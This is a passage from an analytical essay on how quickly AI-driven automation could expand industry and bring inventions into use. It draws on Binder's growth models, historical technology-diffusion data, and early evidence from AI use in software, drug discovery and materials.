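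The other evidence for the last stage comes from living things. A population of fruit flies can double in days. Epoch AI grants that this proves physical things can multiply that fast, but considers the analogy weak because anyone who dislikes the conclusion can pick a slower organism or machine to compare with. The fastest algae double every couple of hours, but they cannot generate electricity or hold up a bridge. Unlike flies, which start from fruit, a robot factory also has to start from ore.

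Binder's estimate for the second stage is much better evidence, because he uses records of what American industry buys and owns. He explains it briefly in Binder (2026), *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, where AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do people's cognitive work at a competitive cost. The calculation goes like this:

1. US government tables for 2017 show what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. Aluminium smelters, for instance, buy electricity, ore and machining.
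2. Other tables show how much equipment and how many buildings each industry has, and how fast they wear out.
3. Robots and computers take over from the workers. A $30,000 robot that replaces labour at $30 an hour, day and night, does $263,000 worth of work a year and pays for itself in six weeks.
4. All output goes into building more capacity. A method from the mathematician John von Neumann then gives the fastest growth at which every industry still gets its inputs.

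Binder estimates that with broad automation the economy would double in about 15 months at today's operating hours, or in ten or eleven months if factories ran as hard as they could in an emergency. If people consumed half of the output, doubling would take 20 months. This is the most detailed version of the argument from broad automation. Trammell and Korinek also conclude that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically.

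Construction delays slow this kind of growth, but less than one might think. For an economy with a single type of capital, Part 3 gives the formula

$$g = a\,e^{-g\tau}$$

Here *a* is the growth rate without delays, τ (tau) is the delay in years between making a piece of equipment and first using it, and *g* is the resulting growth rate. The capacity that opens today comes from the output of τ years ago, when the economy was smaller. With *a* at 0.8, close to Binder's figure for emergency operation, the formula gives the doubling times in the middle column. The last column shows what happens if better machines double *a*.

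| Delay | Doubling time | Doubling time with machines twice as productive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 months | 5 months |
| 6 months | 14 months | 8 months |
| 1 year | 17 months | 11 months |
| 2 years | 22 months | 15 months |
| 5 years | 35 months | 26 months |

A two-year building project counts as a delay of about one year, because builders use the materials gradually. Brooks's average would therefore lengthen the doubling time from ten months to 17, and growth would still be more than three times as fast as the record for a large economy or a national power system. Delays of five years, which are normal for the American grid, would slow growth much more. With delays that long, doubling the productivity of machines would cut the doubling time by only a quarter instead of a half.

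In Part 3, Binder lets the machine economy change its methods but still uses only technology that exists or once existed. It eliminates offices, builds cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and returns to some older processes. For example, a 1947 steel mill needed more workers than a modern one but less machinery per ton, which is an advantage when the workers are cheap robots. With these changes, his central estimate is a doubling time of four to eight months.

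### Solar power that doubles in weeks

Energy is the hardest thing to expand in these calculations. If the economy ran on today's solar panels, the power industry would need about 1.6 years to produce enough to replace its own capital, compared with less than a month for steel or machine tools. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4*, Binder therefore designs a solar power system meant to reproduce as quickly as possible. This is the system that Epoch AI cited.

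Today's silicon panels take about a year to generate the energy that went into making them, because most of their material is there to make them last 25 years. Binder's panel has to last only one year. It is a thin plastic film, like the sheeting farmers lay over fields, and contains two layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing crystal. Robots roll it out and staple it to the ground. He assumes plenty of robot labour, decades' worth of engineering progress, and a sunny site.

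Per square metre, the arithmetic is fairly simple:

1. Sunlight averages 200 watts over day and night. The panel converts a quarter of it and loses a fifth of that to heat, dust and wiring, which leaves 40 watts.
2. The panel weighs 100 grams and takes about 4.1 million joules to make. At 40 joules a second, it earns that back in 1.2 days.
3. Converters, a 1,000-kilometre power line and iron-based batteries for the night raise the energy cost of the whole system to about 900,000 joules for each watt it delivers. It therefore needs 900,000 seconds, or 10.4 days, to pay this back. Nearly two thirds of the energy goes into the cables, converters and power line.

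The smelters, factories and lorries that make all this also take energy to build. If the system grows quickly, each of them has had little time to earn back its own energy, so their cost weighs more heavily the faster the growth. With *g* as growth per day, Binder's numbers give

$$g\,(10.4 + 154\,g) = 1$$

The solution is a growth rate of about 0.054 per day, or a doubling every 13 days. Allowing time to make materials, build the factories and wait for sunrise raises the doubling time to 16 days. The various versions of the design double in between ten days and a month, even with up to 12 days of transport between production stages.

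Some parts of the system do not work well enough yet. Nobody makes this type of perovskite panel on a large scale. The battery's catalyst has to last a year, but researchers have shown it working only for hundreds of hours. The fallback is a simpler catalyst that wastes slightly more power. But durability matters less than usual when the amount of equipment doubles every 16 days, because only about 2% of it would be more than three months old. Panels that failed after three months would hardly slow the growth.

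Although the system is light, it would soon run short of some raw materials. Known reserves of iodine and caesium would run out at around 100 terawatts, five and a half times the world's present power use of 18 terawatts. At Binder's estimate of 16 days per doubling, the system could grow from 18 to 100 terawatts in 40 days. He suggests extracting iodine from seawater and designing panels without caesium, but both solutions would have to be ready within weeks.

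### Today's industry has to build the first machines

Existing factories must build much of a machine economy before it can grow at its own pace. The United States makes many consumer goods but few machine tools, so it cannot immediately switch to rapid growth. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* calculates the fastest possible transition that keeps people's consumption at or above its present level.

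If new plants worked as soon as somebody paid for them, energy output could double in 2.4 years. With an average delay of six months and half of all output invested, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second 2.3. With a one-year delay and 30% of output invested, the first doubling takes 6.7 years. Investing more than about 70% of output does not help, because at that level the industries that make machinery and metals are already growing as fast as they can.

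The imaginary country makes 1,000 inventions a year and can realise 40. If its capacity grew in step with energy output on the 4.3-year path, it would catch up with invention in roughly ten years, and the first two doublings would take most of that time. This estimate covers only the factories and power that inventions need, so a drug trial, for example, would still take as long as before.

All these times are lower limits, since the model assumes a planner who makes the best choice for every industry and robots that work well from the first day. Binder acknowledges that investors may hesitate and that early automated construction would be slower while everyone learns, but his estimates don't include these delays. They also leave out the head start the transition would have if, as he thinks probable, industry had already shifted towards making machines by the time AI could do all work.

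### Weak links in the supply chain

Even 400 industries give only a coarse picture of an economy. A single industry may cover thousands of components, and the tables will not show whether one of those can be made by only one company. Readers of Part 1 thought the most likely example was the most advanced computer chips, which need very specialised machines and have long lead times. One reader suggested that chips might cause no trouble at the first doubling but begin to hold back growth at the fourth.

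Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital such an economy needs, so it could afford to expand chip production early. This addresses the cost of chips but not the time needed to make more of them, and a shortage of even a cheap part can delay an expensive machine. Another reader suggested using older types of chip, which are easier to make. Binder had not looked into chips in detail, and in Part 4 he says that robots, vehicles and chips may be harder to scale up than energy because they need longer supply chains.

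He has a better answer to the objection that machines might never learn some tasks. If people still had to do one task in 20, everyone who had lost their job could move to that task, and output could grow 20-fold before the economy ran out of people to do it. This assumes they can all learn it. If the remaining task were eye surgery, the limit would come much sooner, but a shortage of machine minders or site inspectors would be easier to fix.

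### Designs that fail in practice

Binder used an AI model to work out the lightest factory for each step, and compared the most important ones with the industries that do similar work today. Most of his plants recover the energy used to build them between one and six times as fast as those industries do, which seems possible, but his fleet of delivery lorries does so 19 times as fast. No calculation can include faults that nobody has foreseen, such as a coating that peels off in the first storm. If finding and fixing such faults took five month-long rounds of outdoor tests, the tests would take almost ten times as long as the 16 days in which the system is supposed to double.

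The solar design has a lot of room for error, however. If the rest of the economy takes at least four months to double, solar power could take seven times as long to double as Binder calculates without slowing the rest down. Epoch AI also answers the objection that nobody can predict what a superhuman machine would build. It argues that if a design on paper shows that many AI systems as good as human experts could do something in a few years, much cleverer systems could do it too. If the design works, the estimate is therefore an upper limit on the time needed.

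### Whether anyone would allow it

An EA Forum user who reposted Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a podcast about Binder's work, commented that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is. This seems true of the four essays, which calculate what machines could do if everyone wanted growth. When many people have a say, even ordinary projects can wait a long time, as they do on the American grid.

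In his August 2026 article, Binder argues that regulation would slow an industrial explosion but could hardly stop it, because an automated economy could grow almost anywhere and its neighbours would not want to fall behind. He also calls a few years of diffusion a "rounding error" next to the uncertainty about whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable for a forecast made today, but a few extra years could give a government that already has such machines within its borders time to get laws ready.

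His argument about competition is stronger for the world's total output than for any particular place. A single country with empty desert and few objections could cover the desert with solar film and robot factories. Other countries could import the products, but they would still have to build power lines and water systems at home and get permission to dig up their own streets.

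## How long past inventions took to reach wide use

Solar power took 18, 55 or about 130 years to reach wide use, depending on the starting point. Physicists discovered in the late 1870s that selenium turns light into electricity, and Bell Laboratories made a practical silicon cell in 1954. The first commercial solar plants began to supply the German grid in 1991. All three figures count to 2009, when Germany had a fifth of the solar capacity it had when researchers calculated them a few years later.

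These figures measure different periods, and people often quote one as if it were another. An invention may be possible for some time before anyone makes it, and turning a scientific finding into a prototype also takes time. Realisation starts only after that, and includes the time from invention to first sale and from first sale to wide use.

### The wait before an invention

Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) reports that Brian Potter, who writes the newsletter Construction Physics, used the AI model Claude to examine whether a wide range of inventions could have been made earlier. He found that most could not. For example, nobody could have built an aeroplane before there was an engine with enough power for its weight.

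Potter's count stops when the invention exists, so it doesn't show how slowly inventions come into use. It does bear on the argument between Kelly and *Think Twice*, which used the hot-air balloon to argue that thinking is often the scarce input. If most inventions came soon after they became possible, the balloon is an exception, and a very clever machine in 1850 would have found few overdue inventions. To get the aeroplane, it would first have had to design a better engine and have somebody build one. A surge of invention would have to go through many such sequences, and each step that required building something would add the time it took to build.

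It is hard to say when an invention became possible. Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?* points out that an invention needs a market as well as the right science and technology. Counting the lack of a market as an obstacle makes the measured wait shorter. Historians may also wrongly assume that only the parts the inventor used would have worked. A more serious problem is that a list of past inventions can't include any that have been possible for a century but that nobody has thought of yet, and a cleverer machine might find those first.

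### From science to prototype

In *Tracing the Linkages Between Scientific Research and Energy Innovations*, Perrons, Jaffe and Le (2020) measured the time between scientific papers and the patent applications that cite them. Their data covered energy production applications from 1970 to 2015, which cited more than 18,000 scientific works. For clean energy, the average time from paper to patent application rose from about five years in the 1980s to about eight. For fossil fuels and other "dirty" energy, the average was about 11 years in the most recent decade.

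The average age of the papers a patent cites would also rise if better search tools helped people find old papers, so a rise doesn't necessarily mean that inventors have become slower at using science. Only 2.8% of the patents cite any paper that could be traced in the database, and a patent does not always describe a device that works.

The *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026), from WIPO, the UN's agency for patents and copyright, measures the delay starting from scientific papers instead. Among papers that patents cite, the first citation comes an average of ten years after publication. Inventors learn from each other much faster than they learn from scientists, and the time before a new patent is first cited by a foreign patent has halved in 50 years.

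Machines should shorten this interval a great deal, because they could read every paper on the day it came out and look for uses. The wait could fall from years to days where inventors had overlooked a finding, but it would fall less where somebody first had to do more experiments. These gains would come before realisation begins, so more inventions would be waiting for money and factories.

### Thirteen technologies from invention to wide use

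Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018), in *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, followed 13 technologies from invention to first sale, and from first sale to wide use. They date an invention from the first laboratory test of a prototype. First sale is the year when people could first buy the product or, for power stations, when the first commercial unit supplied the grid. They count a technology as widely used once the number in use reaches 20% of its peak, or 20% of the latest figure if that number is still growing.

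| Technology | Market | Invented | Years to first sale | Years from first sale to wide use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCD television | World | 1988 | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Cash cards and machines | UK | 1964 | 7 | 15 | 22 |
| LED lights | UK | 1992 | 10 | 14 or more | 24 or more |
| Video recorder | UK | 1956 | 19 | 8 | 27 |
| Lithium-ion battery | World | 1979 | 12 | 15 | 27 |
| Mobile phone | US | 1970 | 13 | 16 | 29 |
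| Compact fluorescent bulb | UK | 1976 | 5 | 27 | 32 |
| Nuclear power | France | 1941 | 18 | 21 | 39 |
| Wind power | Denmark | 1957 | 22 | 18 | 40 |
| Cathode ray television | US | 1912 | 26 | 18 | 44 |
| Combined-cycle gas turbine | UK | 1949 | 26 | 20 | 46 |
| Solar power | Germany | 1954 | 37 | 18 | 55 |
| Car | US | 1885 | 23 | 46 | 69 |

The median is 18 years for each part and 32 years for the whole, since medians don't have to add up. Even if a surge of invention had cut the time before the first sale to zero, half of these technologies would still have taken 18 years or more to reach wide use.

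Power stations took a median of 43 years to reach wide use, and consumer products took 27. Products that replaced existing ones usually reached wide use sooner than entirely new ones. The LCD television took less than half as long as the cathode ray television, which first needed somebody to set up broadcasting.

The table's figure of 69 years for the car is misleading because it ignores population growth. The count ends in 1954, when American households first had a fifth of the 258 million vehicles they had in 2014. The population roughly doubled in those 60 years, so by 1954 there was already about one car for every three people. Measured per head, the United States passed the 20% mark in the late 1920s, a little over 40 years after the invention.

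The British gas turbines are the most useful case for judging a take-off. European rules restricted the use of gas in power stations from 1975 to 1990, and Gross and colleagues include those 15 years in the 20 from first sale to wide use. Manufacturers had been selling large turbines in Japan and France since 1970. Once the restriction ended and Britain opened its electricity market to competition, the turbines took only five years to reach the 20% mark. Power companies could therefore build a proven technology quickly when the gas pipes and power lines were already there and new stations were profitable.

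Researchers disagree about whether such fast cases are typical. Benjamin Sovacool has collected others, including nuclear power in France and better cooking stoves in rural China. Arnulf Grubler and his co-authors reply that quick changes mostly involve a replacement for something familiar, a technology already tried in other markets, or an obvious benefit to the buyer. They expect changes to be slow when they need new infrastructure and institutions. Many inventions in a surge would be new everywhere, so the fast cases are a less reliable guide to how fast they would spread, at least at first.

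### New materials

Materials tend to take even longer. Ben Reinhardt's essay *Getting materials out of the lab* (Works in Progress, 2024) estimates that a material takes 40 to 50 years to get from the laboratory to an important use. His main example is carbon fibre, which dates from 1958. The first airliner made mostly of it, the Boeing 787, flew in 2009.

Several steps take up those years. Engineers have to raise output at least a millionfold, from less than a gram a day in a laboratory to more than a tonne a day in a factory. This usually requires a different process, which they first try in a pilot plant. Customers then want the material certified, which means long tests of how it burns, bends and breaks. Finally, somebody has to pay for a full-sized factory before anyone knows what the material is best for. Carbon fibre, for example, began as cheap home insulation. Rolls-Royce tried it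 in aircraft engines in 1968, but the parts broke too easily on impact, and the failure helped to bankrupt the company in 1971.

The estimate rests on very few materials and depends on what counts as an important use. A golfer won a tournament in Japan with a carbon fibre club in 1972, only 14 years after the material's discovery. Reinhardt's other example is the lithium-ion battery, which he dates to 1965. Most people began to use it in the mid-2000s. Gross and colleagues date the same battery to 1979, so they count 27 years instead of about 40.

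Musso's doctoral thesis at MIT, *Beating the System*, studied the history of the most common plastics. He blames the delays in their adoption on technical faults in the materials and on obstacles among the many firms between the maker of a plastic and the final customer. More invention could have removed the faults sooner, but it would have done less to remove the obstacles among firms.

### Adoption lags across countries

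In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

They rarely knew the date of the first user, so they inferred it from the way use grew afterwards. In simplified form, the equation behind this method is

$$\ln(\text{use in year } t) = a + b\,t + c\,\ln(t - v - D)$$

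Here *v* is the year of invention and *D* is the adoption lag. The last term rises steeply just after a technology arrives and flattens out later, so economists can use the bend in a country's curve to estimate when the technology arrived. The constant *a* moves the whole curve up or down and reflects how intensively the country uses the technology after it arrives.

In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), Comin and Mestieri distinguished how soon a technology reaches a country from how intensively the country uses it. They found that the lag between rich and poor countries in adopting new technologies has shrunk, but that the gap in how intensively they use them grew for most of the last two centuries. A technology can therefore arrive quickly and still have little effect on output, because a country with only a few thousand telephones counts as having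 adopted the telephone.

Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the data to 31 technologies in 139 countries. Their estimates are the source of a chart of adoption times from 1750 to 2025, which WIPO published in February 2026. The average lag is 41 years. These are some of the technologies:

| Technology | Invented | Average adoption lag in years |
|---|---|---|
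| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 |
| Passenger railways | 1825 | 78 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Tractors | 1892 | 65 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 |
| Wind power | 1978 | 23 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 3G mobile networks | 2001 | 7 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

These averages describe the world better than they describe the country where a take-off starts, because most of the 139 countries are not rich, and rich countries usually adopted the technologies decades before the average. Poorer countries also used the technologies only about half as intensively as rich ones.

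### Whether the lags are getting shorter

The lags in the table fall by about 1.1% for each year later that a technology was invented, so they halve roughly every 62 years. Among technologies from before 1990, they halve about every 75 years. Among the later ones, they halve every 12 years, but these are only three generations of mobile network.

There are good reasons to distrust the newest figures. Fink and colleagues measure the spread of mobile networks by counting the people who live within reach of a signal, whether or not they use it. Their data end in 2023, so a technology from 2009 could not show a lag of more than 14 years. Their abstract gives an average lag of 15 years for technologies invented since 2000, but their estimates for 3G and 4G are seven years and two years. The chart also puts generative AI at the end of the trend, although WIPO's *How do new technologies diffuse?*,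 the chapter that explains the data, says the technology is too recent for the same kind of estimate.

The kind of technology matters at least as much as the date of its invention. In these data, personal computers, mobile phones and electric cars were all invented in 1973, yet electric cars took 23 years longer to arrive. ChatGPT had users in almost every country within days of its release in 2022, because people already had the devices and the internet. A genetically modified crop takes about 16.5 years on average to get from discovery to approval. A surge of invention would therefore probably bring new software into use within weeks or months, while a new kind of power station could take about as long as before.

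There is some evidence that physical products now spread faster too. WIPO describes a study of 31 household appliances that went on sale in the United States between 1923 and 1996. In the middle of the century, an appliance that had begun to spread could take more than a decade to reach nearly every home that would ever have one. By the 1980s, this took about half as long. Households had become richer, and a microwave oven could plug into an existing socket. A take-off would also raise incomes, so it might speed up the spread of household goods in the same way.

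### The electric motor in American factories

Adopting a new technology may do little to raise output if everything around it stays the same. The economic historian Paul David gave the best-known example in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990).

A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned long iron shafts under the ceilings. Leather belts connected the shafts to the machines, and the whole system ran even if only one machine was in use. Owners put up strong buildings with several floors to carry the shafts and keep the machines close to the engine.

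Thomas Edison's first power stations opened in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took about two more decades to reach half. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with one or several big motors and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some energy but changed little else.

The larger gains came when each machine got its own small motor. A factory could then stop one machine without stopping the others, and its owner could arrange the machines in the order of the work. The building no longer had to hold up heavy shafts, so it could be a light, single-storey structure with better lighting and room to expand. In the 1920s, total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew about five percentage points a year faster than in the decade before. David roughly estimates that electric motors account for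 half of the difference. That share is uncertain because other changes, such as the spread of the assembly line, happened in the same years.

The boom came roughly 40 years after the first power stations because electricity was expensive until large utilities developed, and because engineers and architects had to work out how to design a factory without shafts. Many owners also saw no point in pulling down steam-powered factories that still ran well. New and fast-growing industries switched first because they were putting up new buildings anyway.

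A very clever engineer could have designed the single-storey factory in 1885, which would have saved much of the time spent on learning. But electricity would still have had to become cheap, and the old factories would still have had to wear out.

### Survivors and starting dates

All these studies look mostly at inventions that succeeded. Gross and colleagues chose widely used technologies because there is good data on them. Aerogels, which are extremely light and insulate very well, have existed for decades but remain too expensive for most uses. Including such cases would make the average delay much longer, or impossible to calculate, since some inventions never reach wide use.

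Forecasts that people made before they knew the outcome show what difference this makes. In 1971 Fisher and Pry fitted curves to a series of replacements, in a table reprinted by the National Academies. They projected that the replacement of metal by plastic in cars would be half complete by 1982, but cars are still mostly metal.

Leaving out unfinished cases also makes recent inventions look faster. A study from 2018 can include an invention from 1988 only if it took 30 years or less to spread widely. The LCD television is the fastest technology in the sample and the newest apart from LED lights. The trend towards shorter lags is probably real, since it also appears among technologies old enough to have finished spreading, but samples like this one exaggerate it.

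Starting dates are another source of error, because researchers choose them afterwards. Gross and colleagues date wind power to 1957, and Fink and colleagues date it to 1978, when the first reliable turbine of more than a megawatt opened in Denmark. The later date shortens the lag by 21 years. In the same data, the electric car dates from 1973 because General Motors built a prototype that year, although Americans were buying electric cars in the 1890s. Researchers can therefore get a longer or shorter lag by choosing whether to start with the physics or with the first version that worked well.

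### Which parts of the lag a surge would shorten

A more basic problem with using past lags to predict a take-off is that much of the time inventors and firms spent "realising" an invention went into waiting for other inventions. The silicon solar cell worked in 1954, but it was far too expensive to supply a grid until people found cheaper ways to make it. The electric car needed better batteries. If machines produced many more inventions, the missing ones would come sooner, and these lags would shrink even if nobody built any faster. So it would be a mistake to assume that a similar invention in a surge would take 37 years from invention to first sale, as solar power did. The wait would not disappear, though, because the missing inventions would also need testing and construction.

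Rules are a different kind of obstacle. More invention would not have ended the restriction on gas power stations, but it might have made the restriction more costly and so harder to defend.

The effect of old equipment on the speed of change is the hardest to judge. WIPO and Gross and colleagues both treat long-lived or costly equipment as a cause of slow change, and David's example of steam-powered factories fits this. But Fisher and Pry's table shows that durability alone does not determine how fast a new technology replaces an old one. In the United States, detergent took nearly nine years to go from 10% to 90% of the market it shared with soap, although people use up soap within weeks. A new type of steel furnace took only 10.5 years to make the same gain over the old type, although steel furnaces can last for decades. Plastic floors took 25 years to replace wooden ones.

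Firms scrap working equipment early if the new kind is good enough. Suppose an old machine costs $60 to run per unit of output, and its owner has already paid for it. If a new machine costs $70 a unit, including its purchase price, the owner will keep the old one until it wears out. If the new machine costs only $50 a unit, the owner saves money by replacing the old one today. A surge that brought large improvements would therefore shorten this part of the lag, as long as manufacturers could supply so many new machines at once.

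Very rapid improvement can also delay adoption, because it gives buyers a reason to wait. If a machine costs $100,000 and saves $30,000 a year, a firm that expects the price to fall by 20% next year should buy now, since waiting would cost it $30,000 and save it $20,000. If it expects a 40% fall, it should wait. Firms still kept buying computers through decades of steeply falling prices, presumably because most gained more from a year's use than they would have saved by waiting.

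## What happened where AI multiplied the candidates

Past adoption lags come from periods when inventions arrived at an ordinary pace, so they can't show what happens to the later stages when an early one suddenly speeds up. AI has already made new designs or results much easier to produce in software, drugs, materials and mathematics. Software has the best data, because programmers leave a record of nearly every step.

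### From lines of code to finished programs

Many programmers keep their projects on the website GitHub. A developer writes lines of code in files, saves a set of related changes as a "commit", and then opens a "pull request" to ask colleagues to check the changes and merge them into the project. Developers occasionally package the project as a release, a numbered version that other people can use.

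In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. A same-year comparison would have been poor because many developers who seemed not to use AI were probably using it privately. The table shows the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

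| Measure | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer | Agents working alone | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 25% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured | 30% |

*AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (Eastwood, MIT Sloan) takes its figures of up to 180% more coding activity and 30% more releases from the last column. The comparison is slightly unfair, since the 180% includes agents working alone and the 30% does not. Without those agents, commits rise by 145%, so releases rise about a fifth as much as commits. Nearly all of the agents' effect on releases comes from users of one tool, Claude Code, whose releases rose by 29%. The estimates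 for the other two tools are close to zero.

Some of the early losses may not be real, because AI tends to write longer code for the same job. The drop from pull requests to releases is harder to dismiss. Demirer and colleagues attribute it to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing a launch. But releases can also get larger. If commits rise by 145% and releases by 30%, each release contains almost twice as many commits as before, and a count of releases leaves out whatever users gain from the additional commits.

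To measure the bottleneck, Demirer and colleagues fitted a weak-link model to the autocomplete figures, since autocomplete speeds up only the writing of code. The best fit has an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 and gives each stage's output a weight of 0.75 in the next stage. With those values, an unlimited supply of code would raise the number of files changed by 59%, but releases, four stages later, by only 9%. Agents working alongside developers raised releases by 20%, so if the model is right, they must also have helped with later stages. However, the model is based on just six numbers and assumes that every stage works the same way.

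The surge also reached the app stores. Developers released 30,000 to 50,000 new iPhone apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. Yet total use of the new apps in their first three months was no higher than for earlier batches. The data cannot show whether the additional apps were poor or people had no time to find them.

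Demirer and colleagues also argue that users did not end up with apps that suited them better, because the share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%. This goes a little too far. The share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, so if the number of new apps per month doubled, the number reaching ten ratings would still rise by a third. Users might prefer some of these to the apps they used before, even if they spend no more time on apps overall.

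### A company that ran short of reviewers

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied one business software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told its engineers to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The researchers estimated the effect of AI by comparing the change in each developer's output after they started using it with the change among colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months.

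Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 to 44 a month. The cautious estimate is that AI accounts for a factor of about 1.5, with general changes at the company explaining the rest. For the company as a whole, the change looked like this:

| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| Developers acting as reviewers (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
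| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

Careful human review grew only about as fast as the number of reviewers. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, but the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to about a fifth, so the number with one rose to only about 1.7 times its earlier level. If the company had kept the share at 39%, it could have handled little more than half of the new volume. It let the rest through with a silent approval or only an AI review, and merged about 2.9 times as many pull requests as before. Around nine tenths of the increase therefore passed this stage.

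So review limited output only while the company kept its old standard, which fits Newman's argument that part of the slowdown is a choice. He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes, and were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature after merging AI-written code. These checks would miss damage that takes years to appear, and nobody measured the value of the added code, some of which may be of little use, like the apps that nobody downloaded.

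The company didn't entirely avoid the bottleneck either. AI-written pull requests took 22% longer from first commit to merge or closure than others of similar size. In the survey *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who used AI review reported no less difficulty keeping up with the volume than those who didn't. That is weak evidence against AI review, because developers with the most to review may be the most likely to use it.

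The gains were also much larger in newer projects. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code the company had started since 2022, but by only 12% in older code, an increase that could be due to chance. The newer projects also used more modern programming languages, so age may not be the cause. Still, the pattern resembles that of the electric motor, which helped new factories sooner than old ones.

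### Drugs: less time before trials, little saved in them

Drug candidates pass through three phases of human trials. Phase 1 mainly checks safety in a small group, Phase 2 is the first real test of whether the drug helps patients, and Phase 3 tests whether the benefit holds in a larger group.

AI has not yet greatly increased the number of drugs in these trials. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), a vendor's page, cites a conference analysis that counted 117 AI-enabled drugs from 63 companies that had entered human trials, 60 of which had completed Phase 1. That is equivalent to about half a per cent of the almost 24,000 drugs that Citeline counts in development. These drugs can show whether AI's designs are better, but they provide little evidence of what would happen if there were far too many candidates for the available trial sites.

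According to IntuitionLabs (2026), the FDA had fully approved no AI-discovered drug by October 2026, and the furthest advanced was rentosertib, a treatment for a fatal lung disease. But BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* describes zasocitinib, which has finished Phase 3, as designed with AI. Takeda announced that the FDA had accepted its application for the drug and was due to decide in the first quarter of 2027. The FDA does not record whether a company used AI to find a drug, so whether a drug counts as AI-discovered depends on how much of the work AI must have done.

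DonanımHaber's *Tamamen yapay zeka ile tasarlanan bir ilaç*, a Turkish technology report, says that Insilico Medicine had its drug rentosertib ready for human testing in under two years, instead of the usual four to five. Insilico screened and tested only 78 molecules. AI therefore helped in the laboratory by reducing the number of candidates Insilico had to make.

The saving looks smaller as a share of the whole path to approval. Amodei puts the typical time from the end of this first part to approval at seven to eight years. Cutting the first part from four and a half years to two would then shorten a 12-year path by about a fifth, to nine and a half years. Rentosertib's Phase 3 trial began in July 2026. Insilico Medicine expects it to enrol 320 patients and treat them for 52 weeks (*Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib*, 2026). The trial's lead investigator expects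 approval three to four years after the start of Phase 3 under favourable conditions, which means 2029 or 2030 (statement from Insilico Medicine, 2026).

Better drugs could also save time by failing less often. ProMarket reports a Boston Consulting Group analysis of about two dozen AI-discovered molecules, in which 80–90% succeeded in Phase 1, compared with about half of drugs in general. Only around 40% succeeded in Phase 2, which is ordinary for the industry. The samples are too small to give precise rates. If 20 out of 24 drugs succeeded in Phase 1, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 93%, and if 4 out of 10 succeeded in Phase 2, it could be anywhere from 17% to 69%. PharmaVoice also mentions a candidate for the nerve disease ALS that Verge Genomics identified with AI, which never got beyond Phase 1.

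If these rates are right, 50 of every 100 ordinary candidates reach Phase 2 and 20 pass it, while 85 of every 100 AI candidates reach Phase 2 and 34 pass. The AI candidates produce 70% more successes but require 70% more Phase 2 trials. If places in Phase 2 were the scarce resource, the better results in Phase 1 would produce no additional drugs. AI candidates probably do better only in Phase 1 because a chemist or a machine can design a molecule to be absorbed well and cause little harm, but its success in Phase 2 depends on whether anyone has understood the disease.

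Zasocitinib is a useful test of Amodei's hope that stronger drugs will need smaller trials. In the comparison BioSpace reports, it completely cleared the skin of over 35% of patients in 16 weeks, more than 2.5 times the rate for Sotyktu, an approved rival. A trial with about 170 patients would usually be enough to detect a difference that large, but Takeda applied for approval with results from nearly 3,000. One reason for such numbers is safety testing, which doesn't need fewer patients when the drug is stronger. If a company sees no case of a given side effect in 3,000 people, it can be fairly confident only that the side effect affects fewer than one in 1,000.

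Insilico earned about $106 million in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as much as a year earlier, mainly by licensing drug candidates and working with larger firms. A government that tracked such companies' revenue would see a boom years before any patient could buy the drugs.

### Materials: hundreds of thousands of predicted crystals

The largest jump in candidates came in materials. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant and colleagues, 2023) describes GNoME, a Google DeepMind AI system that predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures. About 380,000 of them should be stable, whereas researchers previously knew of only about 48,000 stable structures. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted structures. This is evidence that the predictions are often right, but it does not show what GNoME added, because those laboratories worked without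 it.

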